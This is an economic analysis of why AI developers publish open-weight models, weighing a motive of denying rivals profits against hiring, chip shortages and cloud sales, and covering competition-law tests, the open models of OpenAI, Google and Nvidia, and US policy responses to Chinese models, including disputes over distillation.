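- Openness helps with recruitment. Fortune (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that it "attracts talent."
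- Outsiders improve the model or build tools for it. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats this as a form of outsourcing.
- Cheap models raise sales of chips or cloud services.
- A developer short of computing capacity can let other companies serve the customers it would have to turn away.
- Researchers often expect one another to share results. Habibi points to nineteenth-century ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England, who freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces.
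- Companies and governments want prestige, or independence from a powerful supplier. In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek lists less reliance on a single provider among the benefits of open weights, as 观察者网 reports.

Independence is the hardest of these motives to separate from rent denial, because a buyer that wants lower prices also wants the leader to earn less from it. But the buyer would be just as happy if the leader cut its price voluntarily, and it doesn't care what the leader earns from other customers.

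### Tests from competition law

Courts face a similar problem when a company sells at very low prices, since it may be competing for customers or trying to drive a competitor out of business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* describes two tests that could still help, although the department withdrew the report in May 2009 and it is not official policy.

The profit-sacrifice test asks whether a company gave up short-run profit by choosing conduct that excluded rivals more than the alternatives would have. The no-economic-sense test asks whether the conduct would have been profitable without the benefit of excluding rivals. In the lawyer Douglas Melamed's version, which the U.S. Department of Justice quotes, conduct is anticompetitive only if it "makes no business sense or is unprofitable" without the exclusion of rivals and the high prices that follow.

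Applied to the release inequality, the no-economic-sense test leaves out R, the gain from weakening a rival:

C + A + I > L

If this holds, publishing makes sense even for a developer that doesn't care what its rivals earn. It holds easily for the advertising company in the earlier example, whose other gains of $200 million exceed its lost profit of $100 million. It doesn't hold for the access seller, even after the seller has fallen so far behind that a closed model would earn only $150 million, because its other gains are worth $120 million. The seller publishes at that point only because it also values its competitors' losses, at $92.5 million. With these figures, rent denial changes the decision whenever L is between $120 million and about $210 million. The company would publish anyway if L were lower and would stay closed if it were higher.

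The department also describes a looser version, which conduct passes if it brought in any profit apart from the gains of excluding rivals. Almost every open release would pass, since publishing costs little and attracts at least a few users. Comparing the release's profit with what a closed model would have earned is more informative.

The profit-sacrifice test has the opposite fault. The advertising company loses sales immediately, while most of its gains come later, so it could fail the test without wishing anyone harm, as could a company that builds a new factory. The department rejected the test partly for this reason. It also thought the no-economic-sense test should not be the only standard, because it is often hard to work out how much of a company's expected profit comes from excluding rivals.

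American courts also ask about recoupment, which is whether the company could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. A trailing AI developer could recoup its losses only if the leaders left the market and nobody replaced them. *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes one way the market could become that concentrated, in which rising training costs leave only a handful of Western and Chinese developers, and they no longer publish their weights. Interconnects suggests that Chinese economic officials want wide adoption first and profits later, as happened with cars and solar panels. That plan requires Chinese companies to win customers, which they could do without OpenAI failing.

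A release that fails the recoupment test is not predatory pricing, but it can still be rent denial. The developer may benefit because the leader has less money for chips and researchers, even if nobody later charges a monopoly price. A government might value reducing the leader's funds for strategic reasons alone.

### *Wallace v. IBM*

In 2006, an American appeals court considered whether giving away software could be predatory pricing. Daniel Wallace wanted to sell either a version of Linux or an operating system he wrote himself. He sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell, claiming they had conspired with the Free Software Foundation and others to eliminate competition by offering Linux at an unbeatable price. Linux's license, the GPL, lets anyone copy and modify the software but requires people who distribute modified versions to do so on the same terms, without charging for the software. A trial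 judge had dismissed the case because Wallace was a would-be producer rather than a consumer.

The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit also ruled against Wallace, but for a different reason. Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion (FindLaw, *Wallace v. International Business Machines Corporation*) accepted that producers can bring predatory-pricing cases. It described predation as having three stages: a company charges low prices, its competitors leave the market, and it then charges monopoly prices, which is the stage the law is concerned with. The GPL keeps the price of Linux low permanently, so the third stage could not happen, and Wallace did not argue that it would.

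Easterbrook also doubted that free software was driving competitors out. Microsoft Office had many more users than the free OpenOffice, and Windows had many more than Linux, because people pay for quality even when an imperfect substitute is free. He rejected Wallace's argument that the GPL was a conspiracy or price fixing, because the license helps people cooperate to make new products and agreements that set maximum prices usually benefit consumers.

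Licenses do not rule out recoupment in AI the way the GPL did for Linux. The GPL also covers later versions of a program, while the MIT license leaves a developer free to close its next model. A developer could in theory give away models until its rivals failed and then start charging. The weights it had already published would stay free, but they would hold down its prices less as they aged. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier version lost half its revenue share in twelve weeks. Recoupment is still very unlikely, because Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to give up, and so would every other developer of strong open models.

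### Observable signs

Outsiders rarely see a developer's estimates of C, A, I, R and L, but they can observe its behavior. Rent denial predicts somewhat different behavior from the other motives.

| Sign | Rent denial predicts | Other motives predict |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Release soon after a leader's launch or just before it raises money | Release when the model is ready or publicity is most useful |
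| License | Any host can sell the model cheaply | Large hosts must pay, or cannot compete with the developer's products |
| Choice of model | The best substitute for the leader's most profitable model | Models that would earn little if closed, or that attract customers |
| After catching up | Continued release, since better models do more damage | Closed flagships, since they could now earn more |
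| Statements | Private plans count the leader's losses as a benefit | Plans concern users, hiring or sales |

Timing is the weakest sign of rent denial because leaders launch models so often that almost any open release comes soon after one of theirs. The clearest reactions, Mistral's after DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's after Kimi K3, were to other open models. Both companies may have been trying to keep users from switching to a different open developer.

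License terms are more useful, because competition among hosts pushes a model's price down. Alibaba did publish its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but 虎嗅网 reports that the license requires companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue to get a separate agreement if they host the model for others or sell AI assistants for coding or office work. The license lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such assistants, and it exempts translation and shopping tools. A company trying to reduce Anthropic's profits would want every coding tool to switch to Qwen, so these restrictions are close to the opposite of what rent denial predicts. Alibaba left the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

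Moonshot's license also protects its revenue. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold for hosting companies "comically low," because almost every cloud platform that resells models is over it. But some Chinese hosts fall below it. SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of tokens in China, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025.

Moonshot is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. The talks are at an early stage, but some smaller cloud companies have already signed similar agreements. The head of DigitalOcean, an American host, told Reuters that its paid arrangement with Moonshot includes technical help and early access to the next model.

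A royalty like this would also protect some of the leaders' profit. Suppose a host needs $16.80 to cover its costs and earn a normal return on the example job from July, for which Moonshot charges $24. Without a royalty, competition would push the price down to $16.80. If Moonshot takes 30 percent, the host has to charge $24 to keep $16.80. That raises the most Anthropic can charge for the job by $7.20.

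DeepSeek's MIT license lets any host sell its models without paying, as rent denial predicts, but the release may also make economic sense without any harm to OpenAI. The newsletter writer Linas reports that Liang, in the unconfirmed transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, said DeepSeek sets prices so that its hardware pays for itself in ten months. Linas calculates that this is roughly a sixfold profit on computing costs. Liang also said that outside hosts could not match DeepSeek's costs. If he is right, hosts barely undercut DeepSeek because their costs are higher, not because DeepSeek makes almost nothing on each token. DeepSeek could then publish its weights and still keep most of its customers.

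DeepSeek's price increase in August 2026 fits this explanation. On the day DeepSeek published updated V4-Pro weights, it announced that the price of output tokens would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million at peak hours. A company whose main goal was to keep AI cheap would have had little reason to raise its prices, although outside hosts could still charge less to run the same weights.

### What continued openness implies

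A developer's behavior as it catches up is the most informative of the public signs, because the cost of publishing grows. The condition for publishing used earlier can be rearranged to show how much each dollar its competitors lose must be worth to the developer (r):

r > (s − G/M) / (1 − s)

Suppose a release would destroy $4 billion of profit (M), the developer would have earned 20 percent of that with a closed model (s), and its other gains from the release come to $200 million (G). For publishing to be worthwhile, r must be at least (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.80, or about 0.19. A developer that publishes is therefore acting as if each dollar its competitors lose were worth at least 19 cents to it. If that seems too high, the developer may be gaining more in other ways than outsiders realize, or a government may be rewarding it for publishing.

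Nobody outside the company can measure s or G precisely, but the trend is easier to see. Moonshot has come closer to the leaders than any other open developer, and TechNode reported that it still published its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. The release fits rent denial better than Moonshot's license does. But royalties and a chip shortage reduce what Moonshot loses by publishing, so the release isn't strong evidence that Moonshot values its rivals' losses.

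### What developers say

Public statements are weak evidence of motive, since few executives would admit to wanting a competitor to fail. Translation makes them even weaker. The wording of Liang's 2024 interview in Fortune, "cultural, not just commercial," includes a commercial motive that is less prominent in ChinaTalk's translation. In MR Online's translation, he says of the price war that "we never intended to be a disruptor."

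Executives' private statements to investors deserve more weight, because a founder raising money has good reason to mention any advantage, including harm to a competitor. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang argued to investors that open source was compatible with making money, which is an ordinary commercial defense of openness.

### Five developers compared

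In the table, "yes" means that the evidence fits rent denial, although it may fit another motive equally well.

| Sign | Meta | Mistral | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| License | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Choice of model | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| After catching up | No | No | Too early to tell | Yes | Too early to tell |
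| Statements | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Best alternative explanation | Cheaper AI for its own apps | Finding customers | Research norms, recruitment | Adoption, shortage of chips | Cloud sales |

Meta and Mistral are rated "partly" on their statements because each complained about the leaders' margins or power while hoping to profit from its own models. Mistral's rating on licensing is mixed because it restricted hosts in 2024.

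DeepSeek's choices about what to publish and how fit rent denial best, but a research company with unusually low costs would make the same choices. Alibaba fits worst. Other motives can explain the releases of all five developers, although some of them may well be pleased by the effect on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Internal documents could settle whether a release was meant to deny a rival profits. The strongest evidence would be a board paper showing that the company estimated how much revenue the release would cost OpenAI, counted that loss as a benefit, and would otherwise have kept the model closed. An email celebrating a fall in a rival's share price would be much weaker evidence, because the sender could be pleased by a result nobody had planned. For a state strategy, the equivalent evidence would be a subsidy that developers receive only if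 they publish their best models and let anyone host them without paying.

A developer's behavior could be almost as convincing. Suppose a developer turned down a large payment for exclusive rights to its model and then gave the model away, despite having no cloud business, no need to recruit and no plans to raise money. The few remaining explanations would include a wish to hurt a rival and a belief in open research.

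A release often has no single motive. The access seller that had fallen further behind needed both its ordinary gains and its gain from weakening rivals to justify publishing. Within a company, researchers may also support a release because they want to share their work, while executives support it because they want cheaper AI.

### When the motive matters

Motives matter most for predicting what a developer will do next. A company that publishes because it lacks chips may stop when it gets more of them, since it would then lose more by publishing. A company seeking attention may stop once it is famous. A company that wants to weaken a leader has a reason to continue as long as the leader's profits threaten it, but it might stop if the two became partners.

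Intent matters less in American competition law than one might expect. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that the rules on a single company's conduct apply only if it has monopoly power or is likely to get it, and that harm to competitors alone is not illegal. A trailing developer will usually fall outside these rules, whatever its executives wrote to each other about their motives. Other countries may be stricter. The Litigator's *Is free software criminal?* (2007) noted that Canadian courts had not made recoupment a requirement for predatory pricing, so the defense that succeeded in *Wallace* might not be enough there, though it doubted that open-source software threatened competition.

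The immediate effect of a release on a leader does not depend on the motive behind it. Kimi K3 limits what Anthropic can charge by the same amount whether Moonshot wanted to hurt Anthropic, hire researchers or use other companies' chips. The motive matters to Anthropic's plans only because it affects what Anthropic expects Moonshot to do next. If Anthropic thinks Moonshot will close its models once it catches up, Anthropic can accept lower profits while it waits. Waiting makes much less sense against a developer that intends to keep releasing open weights.

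## Open models released by the leaders themselves

A leader that expects open releases to continue can publish open models of its own. Developers who start with a leader's free model get used to its tools and may later buy a better model from the same company. If they would otherwise have used a rival's open model, the rival also loses their bug reports and the software they would have written for it. A free model gives customers one more reason not to pay for the leader's closed models, but the leader can keep it much weaker than the ones it sells.

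### The fighting brand

In marketing, a fighting brand is a cheap product that an established company launches against a low-cost competitor. It lets the company compete for customers who care most about price without cutting the price of its main product. Intel launched the Celeron in 1998, when AMD and others were selling cheaper processors for inexpensive PCs. The first Celeron was a Pentium II without the fast cache memory, and it was too slow to impress many people. A few months later, Intel added some cache, and the new Celeron came so close to the Pentium II's speed that many enthusiasts bought it instead.

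Intel earned money on every Celeron and could change the price or stop making it. A leader that publishes weights under a permissive license earns nothing when other companies run them, and it can't withdraw the model if the rival gives up. The leader mainly controls how good the model is at release.

Releasing an open model can reduce what a leader can charge for its flagship. The leader can charge a buyer no more than the flagship's extra value over the best open model, after running costs. A buyer will choose the leader's open model over a rival's only if it is worth more to that buyer, and the leader must then charge that buyer less for the flagship. The leader can avoid this loss only by winning users who would not have bought the flagship anyway.

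The table gives invented figures for two buyers. The hospital can't send patient records to an outside server, so the flagship is worth nothing to it. It also has only one modest machine.

| Value to the buyer, $ a month | Coding company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100 | 0 |
| Rival's open model | 40 | 5 |
| Leader's small open model | 20 | 20 |
| Leader's large open model | 60 | 15 |

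Before the leader publishes anything, it can charge the coding company up to $60. If it publishes either the small model or the large one, the hospital switches from the rival's model. The coding company will still pay $60 if the leader publishes the small model, but at most $40 if it publishes the large one. The leader should therefore publish the small model, as long as it gains something from having the hospital as a user.

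### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. Both are available under the Apache 2.0 license, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a usage policy.

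In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model matched or beat its paid o4-mini model on competition coding, general problem solving and the use of software tools. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) ranked the larger model above o3-mini but below o4-mini and o3.

OpenAI declined to compare the models with Chinese ones, as Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported. Artificial Analysis made the comparison a day later, on the version of its index then in use:

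| Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 671 billion | 59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 48 |

The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, was slightly weaker than DeepSeek's R1 and clearly weaker than Alibaba's model. Its advantage was its smaller size, since R1's files were more than ten times as large. Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

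The free model was still good enough to compete with OpenAI's paid models. Outside hosts charged a median of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens, so a job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens cost $1.14. The same job cost $7.70 on o4-mini, which also used about four times as many tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests. However, OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later, so the free model mostly undercut models that OpenAI was about to replace.

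OpenAI protected its newer models in other ways too. The gpt-oss models handle only text, and OpenAI told developers who wanted images or built-in tools that its API remained the best option. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the models' design, according to Goldman. If so, competitors could learn little from the weights about how OpenAI's best models work.

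Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Chinese models had influenced the decision. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* quotes him as saying that if OpenAI did not release open models, the world would be "mostly built on Chinese open source models." He said this factor "loomed large" but was not the only one. He may have exaggerated its influence, since the explanation suited an American audience worried about China. But he had already said in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

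The gpt-oss models work with the Responses API, the interface developers use for OpenAI's paid models, so a company can start with the free model and move to a paid one without rewriting much of its software. That may not keep the company with OpenAI, because much of what it learns from running gpt-oss, such as how to host a model and test its answers, would also help it run Qwen.

### Google's Gemma

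Google published its first Gemma models in February 2024, almost a year before DeepSeek-R1, so it did not begin releasing open models in response to DeepSeek's success. Google has more to gain from free models than OpenAI does. RedMonk argues that Google develops models partly to bring business to its cloud, and that its advertising profits can pay for them. Gemma also helps Android, because the smallest current models run offline on phones and developers can use them to prototype apps for Gemini Nano 4, a phone version of Google's closed Gemini model.

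The current family, Gemma 4, came out in April 2026 in four sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma 4* describes the models as a complement to the company's closed Gemini models and says they came from the same research as Gemini 3. The largest ranked third among open models on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. In June, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced another version for laptops. Google's closed models have since moved on to Gemini 4, but Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still features Gemma 4. The gap between Google's free and paid models can grow in this way without any change to Gemma.

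With Gemma 4, Google also adopted the Apache 2.0 license. Earlier versions had a custom license that restricted some uses and let Google change the terms at any time. VentureBeat reported that the need for legal review of those terms had pushed many companies toward Mistral or Qwen. Changing the license was an inexpensive way for a leader to compete, because it made Gemma more attractive without requiring Google to make the model more capable.

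Google may have held back a bigger model. A Hugging Face user asked the company to release a 124-billion-parameter Gemma 4 that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, had reportedly mentioned. Such a model might have competed with Gemini, but Google could equally have had technical reasons not to release it. The post is not evidence for either explanation.

Google has continued to publish open models since Kimi K3's release. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026), published on October 6, introduced a model that turns text, images and other material into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare them. The model does not write text or code, so it can't compete with Kimi K3 and poses little threat to Gemini.

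### Nvidia's Nemotron

Nvidia is a chip company, so it has no closed flagship model to protect. It gains when people run its Nemotron models, and also when they run Qwen or Kimi on Nvidia hardware. It therefore has less need than OpenAI to win users from Chinese models, although it would lose sales if those models led customers to Huawei's chips.

The difference shows in the size of the models each company will publish. RedMonk observes that American open models are usually small enough to run on local hardware, while Chinese ones usually have at least 70 billion parameters. By the end of April 2026, the three most capable open models each had more than a trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* reports that Nvidia is working toward an open model of that size. Such a model could help Nvidia even if it took much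 revenue from OpenAI and Google, as long as total demand for chips rose. But those two companies also buy enormous amounts of computing hardware, so Nvidia would not want to hurt them too badly.

### How much people use these models

The leaders' open models look successful by download counts. Google announced in August 2026 that Gemma had passed a billion downloads (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). The first 400 million took more than two years, and the next 600 million took less than five months. Gemma 4 alone accounted for 150 million by June 9 (Eisinger, 2026, *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4*). The new license and the better models may each have contributed to the faster growth.

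*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. The table combines its figures with the companies' own claims, which are based on different and partly undisclosed methods.

| Models | Downloads | Counted by | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3 billion | Alibaba | August 2026 |
| Gemma | 1 billion | Google | August 2026 |
| gpt-oss, both sizes | 106 million | Lambert and Brand | May 2026 |
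| Nvidia's open models, since August 2025 | 31 million | Lambert and Brand | March 2026 |

Each of the two gpt-oss models was the most downloaded in its size class. Lambert and Brand also compared each model with the tenth-most-downloaded model in its class at the same age. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 times as many after a week and 11 times as many after two months. Both gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super were in the class from 100 to 250 billion parameters, where there was little competition. In that class, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads and the next model had 6.1 million.

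Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated tests often download the same small model repeatedly, while a hosting company can download a large one once and serve thousands of customers. theCUBE Research reports that, among Hugging Face models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 percent.

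Token counts favor Chinese developers much more. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. That left at most 27 percent for American and European open models combined, although the data covered only the ten most-used open models each month. RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese open models had 63 percent of businesses' token use on OpenRouter by summer 2026. In September, TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* reported that the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on OpenRouter had fallen from about 70 percent to 30 percent in roughly a year. That figure includes their closed models, so it doesn't measure use of gpt-oss or Gemma, but releasing free models did not keep these customers with the leaders.

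### Whether open models protect the leaders

By Altman's own standard, gpt-oss has not worked. Developers build mostly on Chinese models, which were the basis for 70 percent of the new modified versions published in February 2026. Chinese models led American ones by 23 million cumulative downloads just before gpt-oss was released and by 428 million in March 2026. OpenAI's 79 million downloads by that spring were less than a fifth of the gap, though the gap might have been wider without gpt-oss.

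The market for small models is also more competitive than the hospital example implies, because Alibaba publishes them too. In February 2026, six of its small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Eight of the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters were Chinese, and the other two were Meta's. Models this large put the most pressure on the leaders' flagship prices, and gpt-oss and Gemma are much smaller. A company that uses Kimi K3 for difficult coding work would have little reason to switch to either one.

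The leaders' free models therefore seem to cost them little and protect little of their profit. Gpt-oss is still useful for low-budget work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b* puts its cost at $0.11 per test task, compared with $1.10 for Anthropic's model at its lowest effort setting. But a buyer who needs only that quality can already choose among many cheap models. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna is closer to a true fighting brand, because OpenAI earns money from it and can change its price, as it did in July 2026 with an 80 percent cut.

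Taking users from a rival's open model may not hurt the rival much. If a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines switches to gpt-oss, DeepSeek loses some influence and some improvements from outside developers, but no revenue. Moonshot could lose revenue too, because its license lets it charge large hosts.

As Chinese open models improve, the leaders can publish better models without lowering their own prices further. In the earlier example, the leader can publish a model worth up to $40 to the coding company without having to cut its price again, because the rival's open model is already worth that much. If the rival's next model is worth $60, the leader can publish the large model it had been holding back and lose no more than the rival's release has already cost it.

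Customers who refuse to use Chinese models are the main exception. If the coding company is one of them and has no other open model to use, the leader can charge it $100. Publishing the small model lowers that to $80, and publishing the large one lowers it to $40. If OpenAI published a strong open model, it would therefore lose the most revenue from the customers least likely to leave for Kimi or Qwen. But Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and Amazon published Ergo in December, so these customers can now use large American open models. The better those models become, the less OpenAI and Google gain by keeping their own large models closed.

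## Answering open rivals through government policy

A leader losing customers to an open model can ask the government to make that model harder to use or the next one harder to build. Either could protect the leader's prices for much less than it costs to train a better model. The restrictions might also make the country safer, which is the main reason American AI companies have given for wanting them.

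### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares predatory pricing with raising competitors' costs as ways for a dominant company to hurt its competitors. In predatory pricing, the dominant company loses money faster than its competitors because it sells the most. Competitors whose costs rise soon produce less, so the dominant company can raise its price or sell more even if none of them leaves the market. A required product standard, for example, may keep competitors out while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

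In their analysis, a dominant company faces many small competitors. Raising the competitors' costs is profitable if:

rise in the price the company can charge for its current output > rise in its own average cost

A company may welcome a regulation that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise sufficiently more. Salop and Scheffman mention an industry-wide wage agreement that, by one account, disproportionately raised costs for small firms that relied heavily on labor.

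In the earlier example with July 2026 prices, Kimi K3 did a job for $24. A buyer who lost $200 from each failure would pay Anthropic at most $44, because Fable failed at one job in ten and Kimi K3 at two in ten. If a new rule made the buyer spend $15 a job on legal review whenever it used a Chinese model, Anthropic could charge up to $59. At that price, it would gain $13 a job after spending $2 a job on lobbying and compliance. To raise its maximum price by $15 through research instead, Anthropic would have to cut Fable's failure rate from 10 percent to 2.5 percent.

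OpenAI and Anthropic gain less from rules aimed at China if buyers can switch to open models that the rules don't cover, such as Meta's and Amazon's. For example, if an American model as reliable as Kimi K3 costs $30 a job, Anthropic can charge only $50.

### What the American labs requested

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI (2025) submitted its requests to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing an AI plan. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available," compared it to the Chinese telecom company Huawei, and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic policy group, accused OpenAI of asking the government to ban a competitor and called the request protectionist.

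OpenAI's actual request was narrower. It proposed security requirements for data centers in countries that would get the freest access to American AI technology, possibly including a ban on Chinese equipment and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks." Such a ban could still have taken DeepSeek off much of the market, since a host can't sell a model its data center isn't allowed to run. OpenAI also warned that DeepSeek would have to hand over user data to the Chinese government, but that concern applies to DeepSeek's own app and API, not to a copy of the weights on an American server.

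OpenAI used most of the submission to ask for help for American companies. It wanted federal protection from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted material, support for building data centers and power supplies, and more government use of AI.

In 2026, the labs turned to distillation. On February 12, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies had gotten access through resellers. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's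 campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic called for a coordinated response from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. It also argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting chip exports, because distilling at large scale requires advanced chips. It didn't ask for a ban on Chinese models. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the China committee in April.

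In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block the release of frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* points out that American regulators can't directly control what a Chinese company publishes. The proposal would therefore have applied most directly to Anthropic and its American competitors, so it would have been a poor way to stop Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.

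OpenAI's Dean Ball came closer to describing a strategy of raising rivals' costs. In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, he wrote that he expected the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for users of Chinese models instead of banning them. Agencies would do this through informal guidance that spread fear and doubt. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, questioned whether he was predicting this or hoping for it. Like the $15 legal review in the example, such guidance would still let companies use Kimi K3 but give them more reason to pay for an American model.

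### How much distillation explains

Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission, and over how much it has helped them. American labs try to prevent unauthorized distillation by checking customers' identities, watching for suspicious patterns of use and limiting what their models' answers reveal.

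The American government has largely accepted the labs' account. In April 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, summarizes the concern as harm to the American market. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement," and named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

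Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, considers distillation a real problem but doubts that it alone could have brought Kimi K3 so close to the American leaders. He credits Chinese developers' talent and resources as well. Semafor noted that some AI experts also doubted the White House's claim that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable.

Anthropic's own figures partly support these doubts. MiniMax collected about 13 million exchanges and Moonshot 3.4 million, yet Moonshot later built the stronger models. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the total. However, the figures include only exchanges Anthropic had detected by February, and a few well-chosen exchanges could be more useful than millions of ordinary ones.

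Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The release was delayed partly because American companies had improved their safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If this is right, Z.ai relied on distillation enough that losing it disrupted the company's plans. But that month Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of the planned GLM-5.5 and said could match much larger models.

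Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese developers time and money without accounting for most of what they can do. Many people in the industry also have little sympathy for the labs' complaint, because the labs trained their models on other people's work without permission or payment. That objection somewhat weakens any claim to own a model's outputs, but it doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

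### What the government has done

The table lists the main options for discouraging the use of Chinese models, from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Companies learn about a suspected risk | Agencies issued one on distillation in September |
| Procurement limit | Government agencies can't buy or use the model | Incomplete at best |
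| Disclosure duty | Companies must tell the public that they use it | Under discussion |
| Host liability | Hosting companies must pay for harm it causes | Not adopted |
| Entity List | American companies need a license to export to the developer | No developer listed over distillation |
| Ban | American companies can't use the model | Officials considered it in July |

The US government hasn't kept Chinese models out of its own systems. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which reprints a Reuters story of November 18, says a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

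Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and OSTP had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that its customer service agent runs on Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger businesses or Beijing, but it wasn't clear that the idea had much support within the administration. Airbnb responded that it mostly uses American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through approved providers based in the United States. A disclosure rule would protect the leaders' prices only where customers care where a company's AI comes from, because other companies would lose little business by disclosing.

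The Commerce Department's Entity List is a harsher measure, but it isn't designed to keep a published model off the American market. It restricts Americans' exports to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Z.ai is already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, yet American hosts have continued to sell access to its GLM models. Listing makes it harder for a developer to get American chips and may scare off some customers.

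DeepSeek nearly joined Z.ai on the US Entity List. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The grounds for listing DeepSeek were alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, according to *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026), so the listing would not have been a punishment for distillation.

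Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions that stopped Americans from paying a developer would probably hurt Moonshot more than DeepSeek. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to sell Kimi K3, whereas anyone can host DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models without paying.

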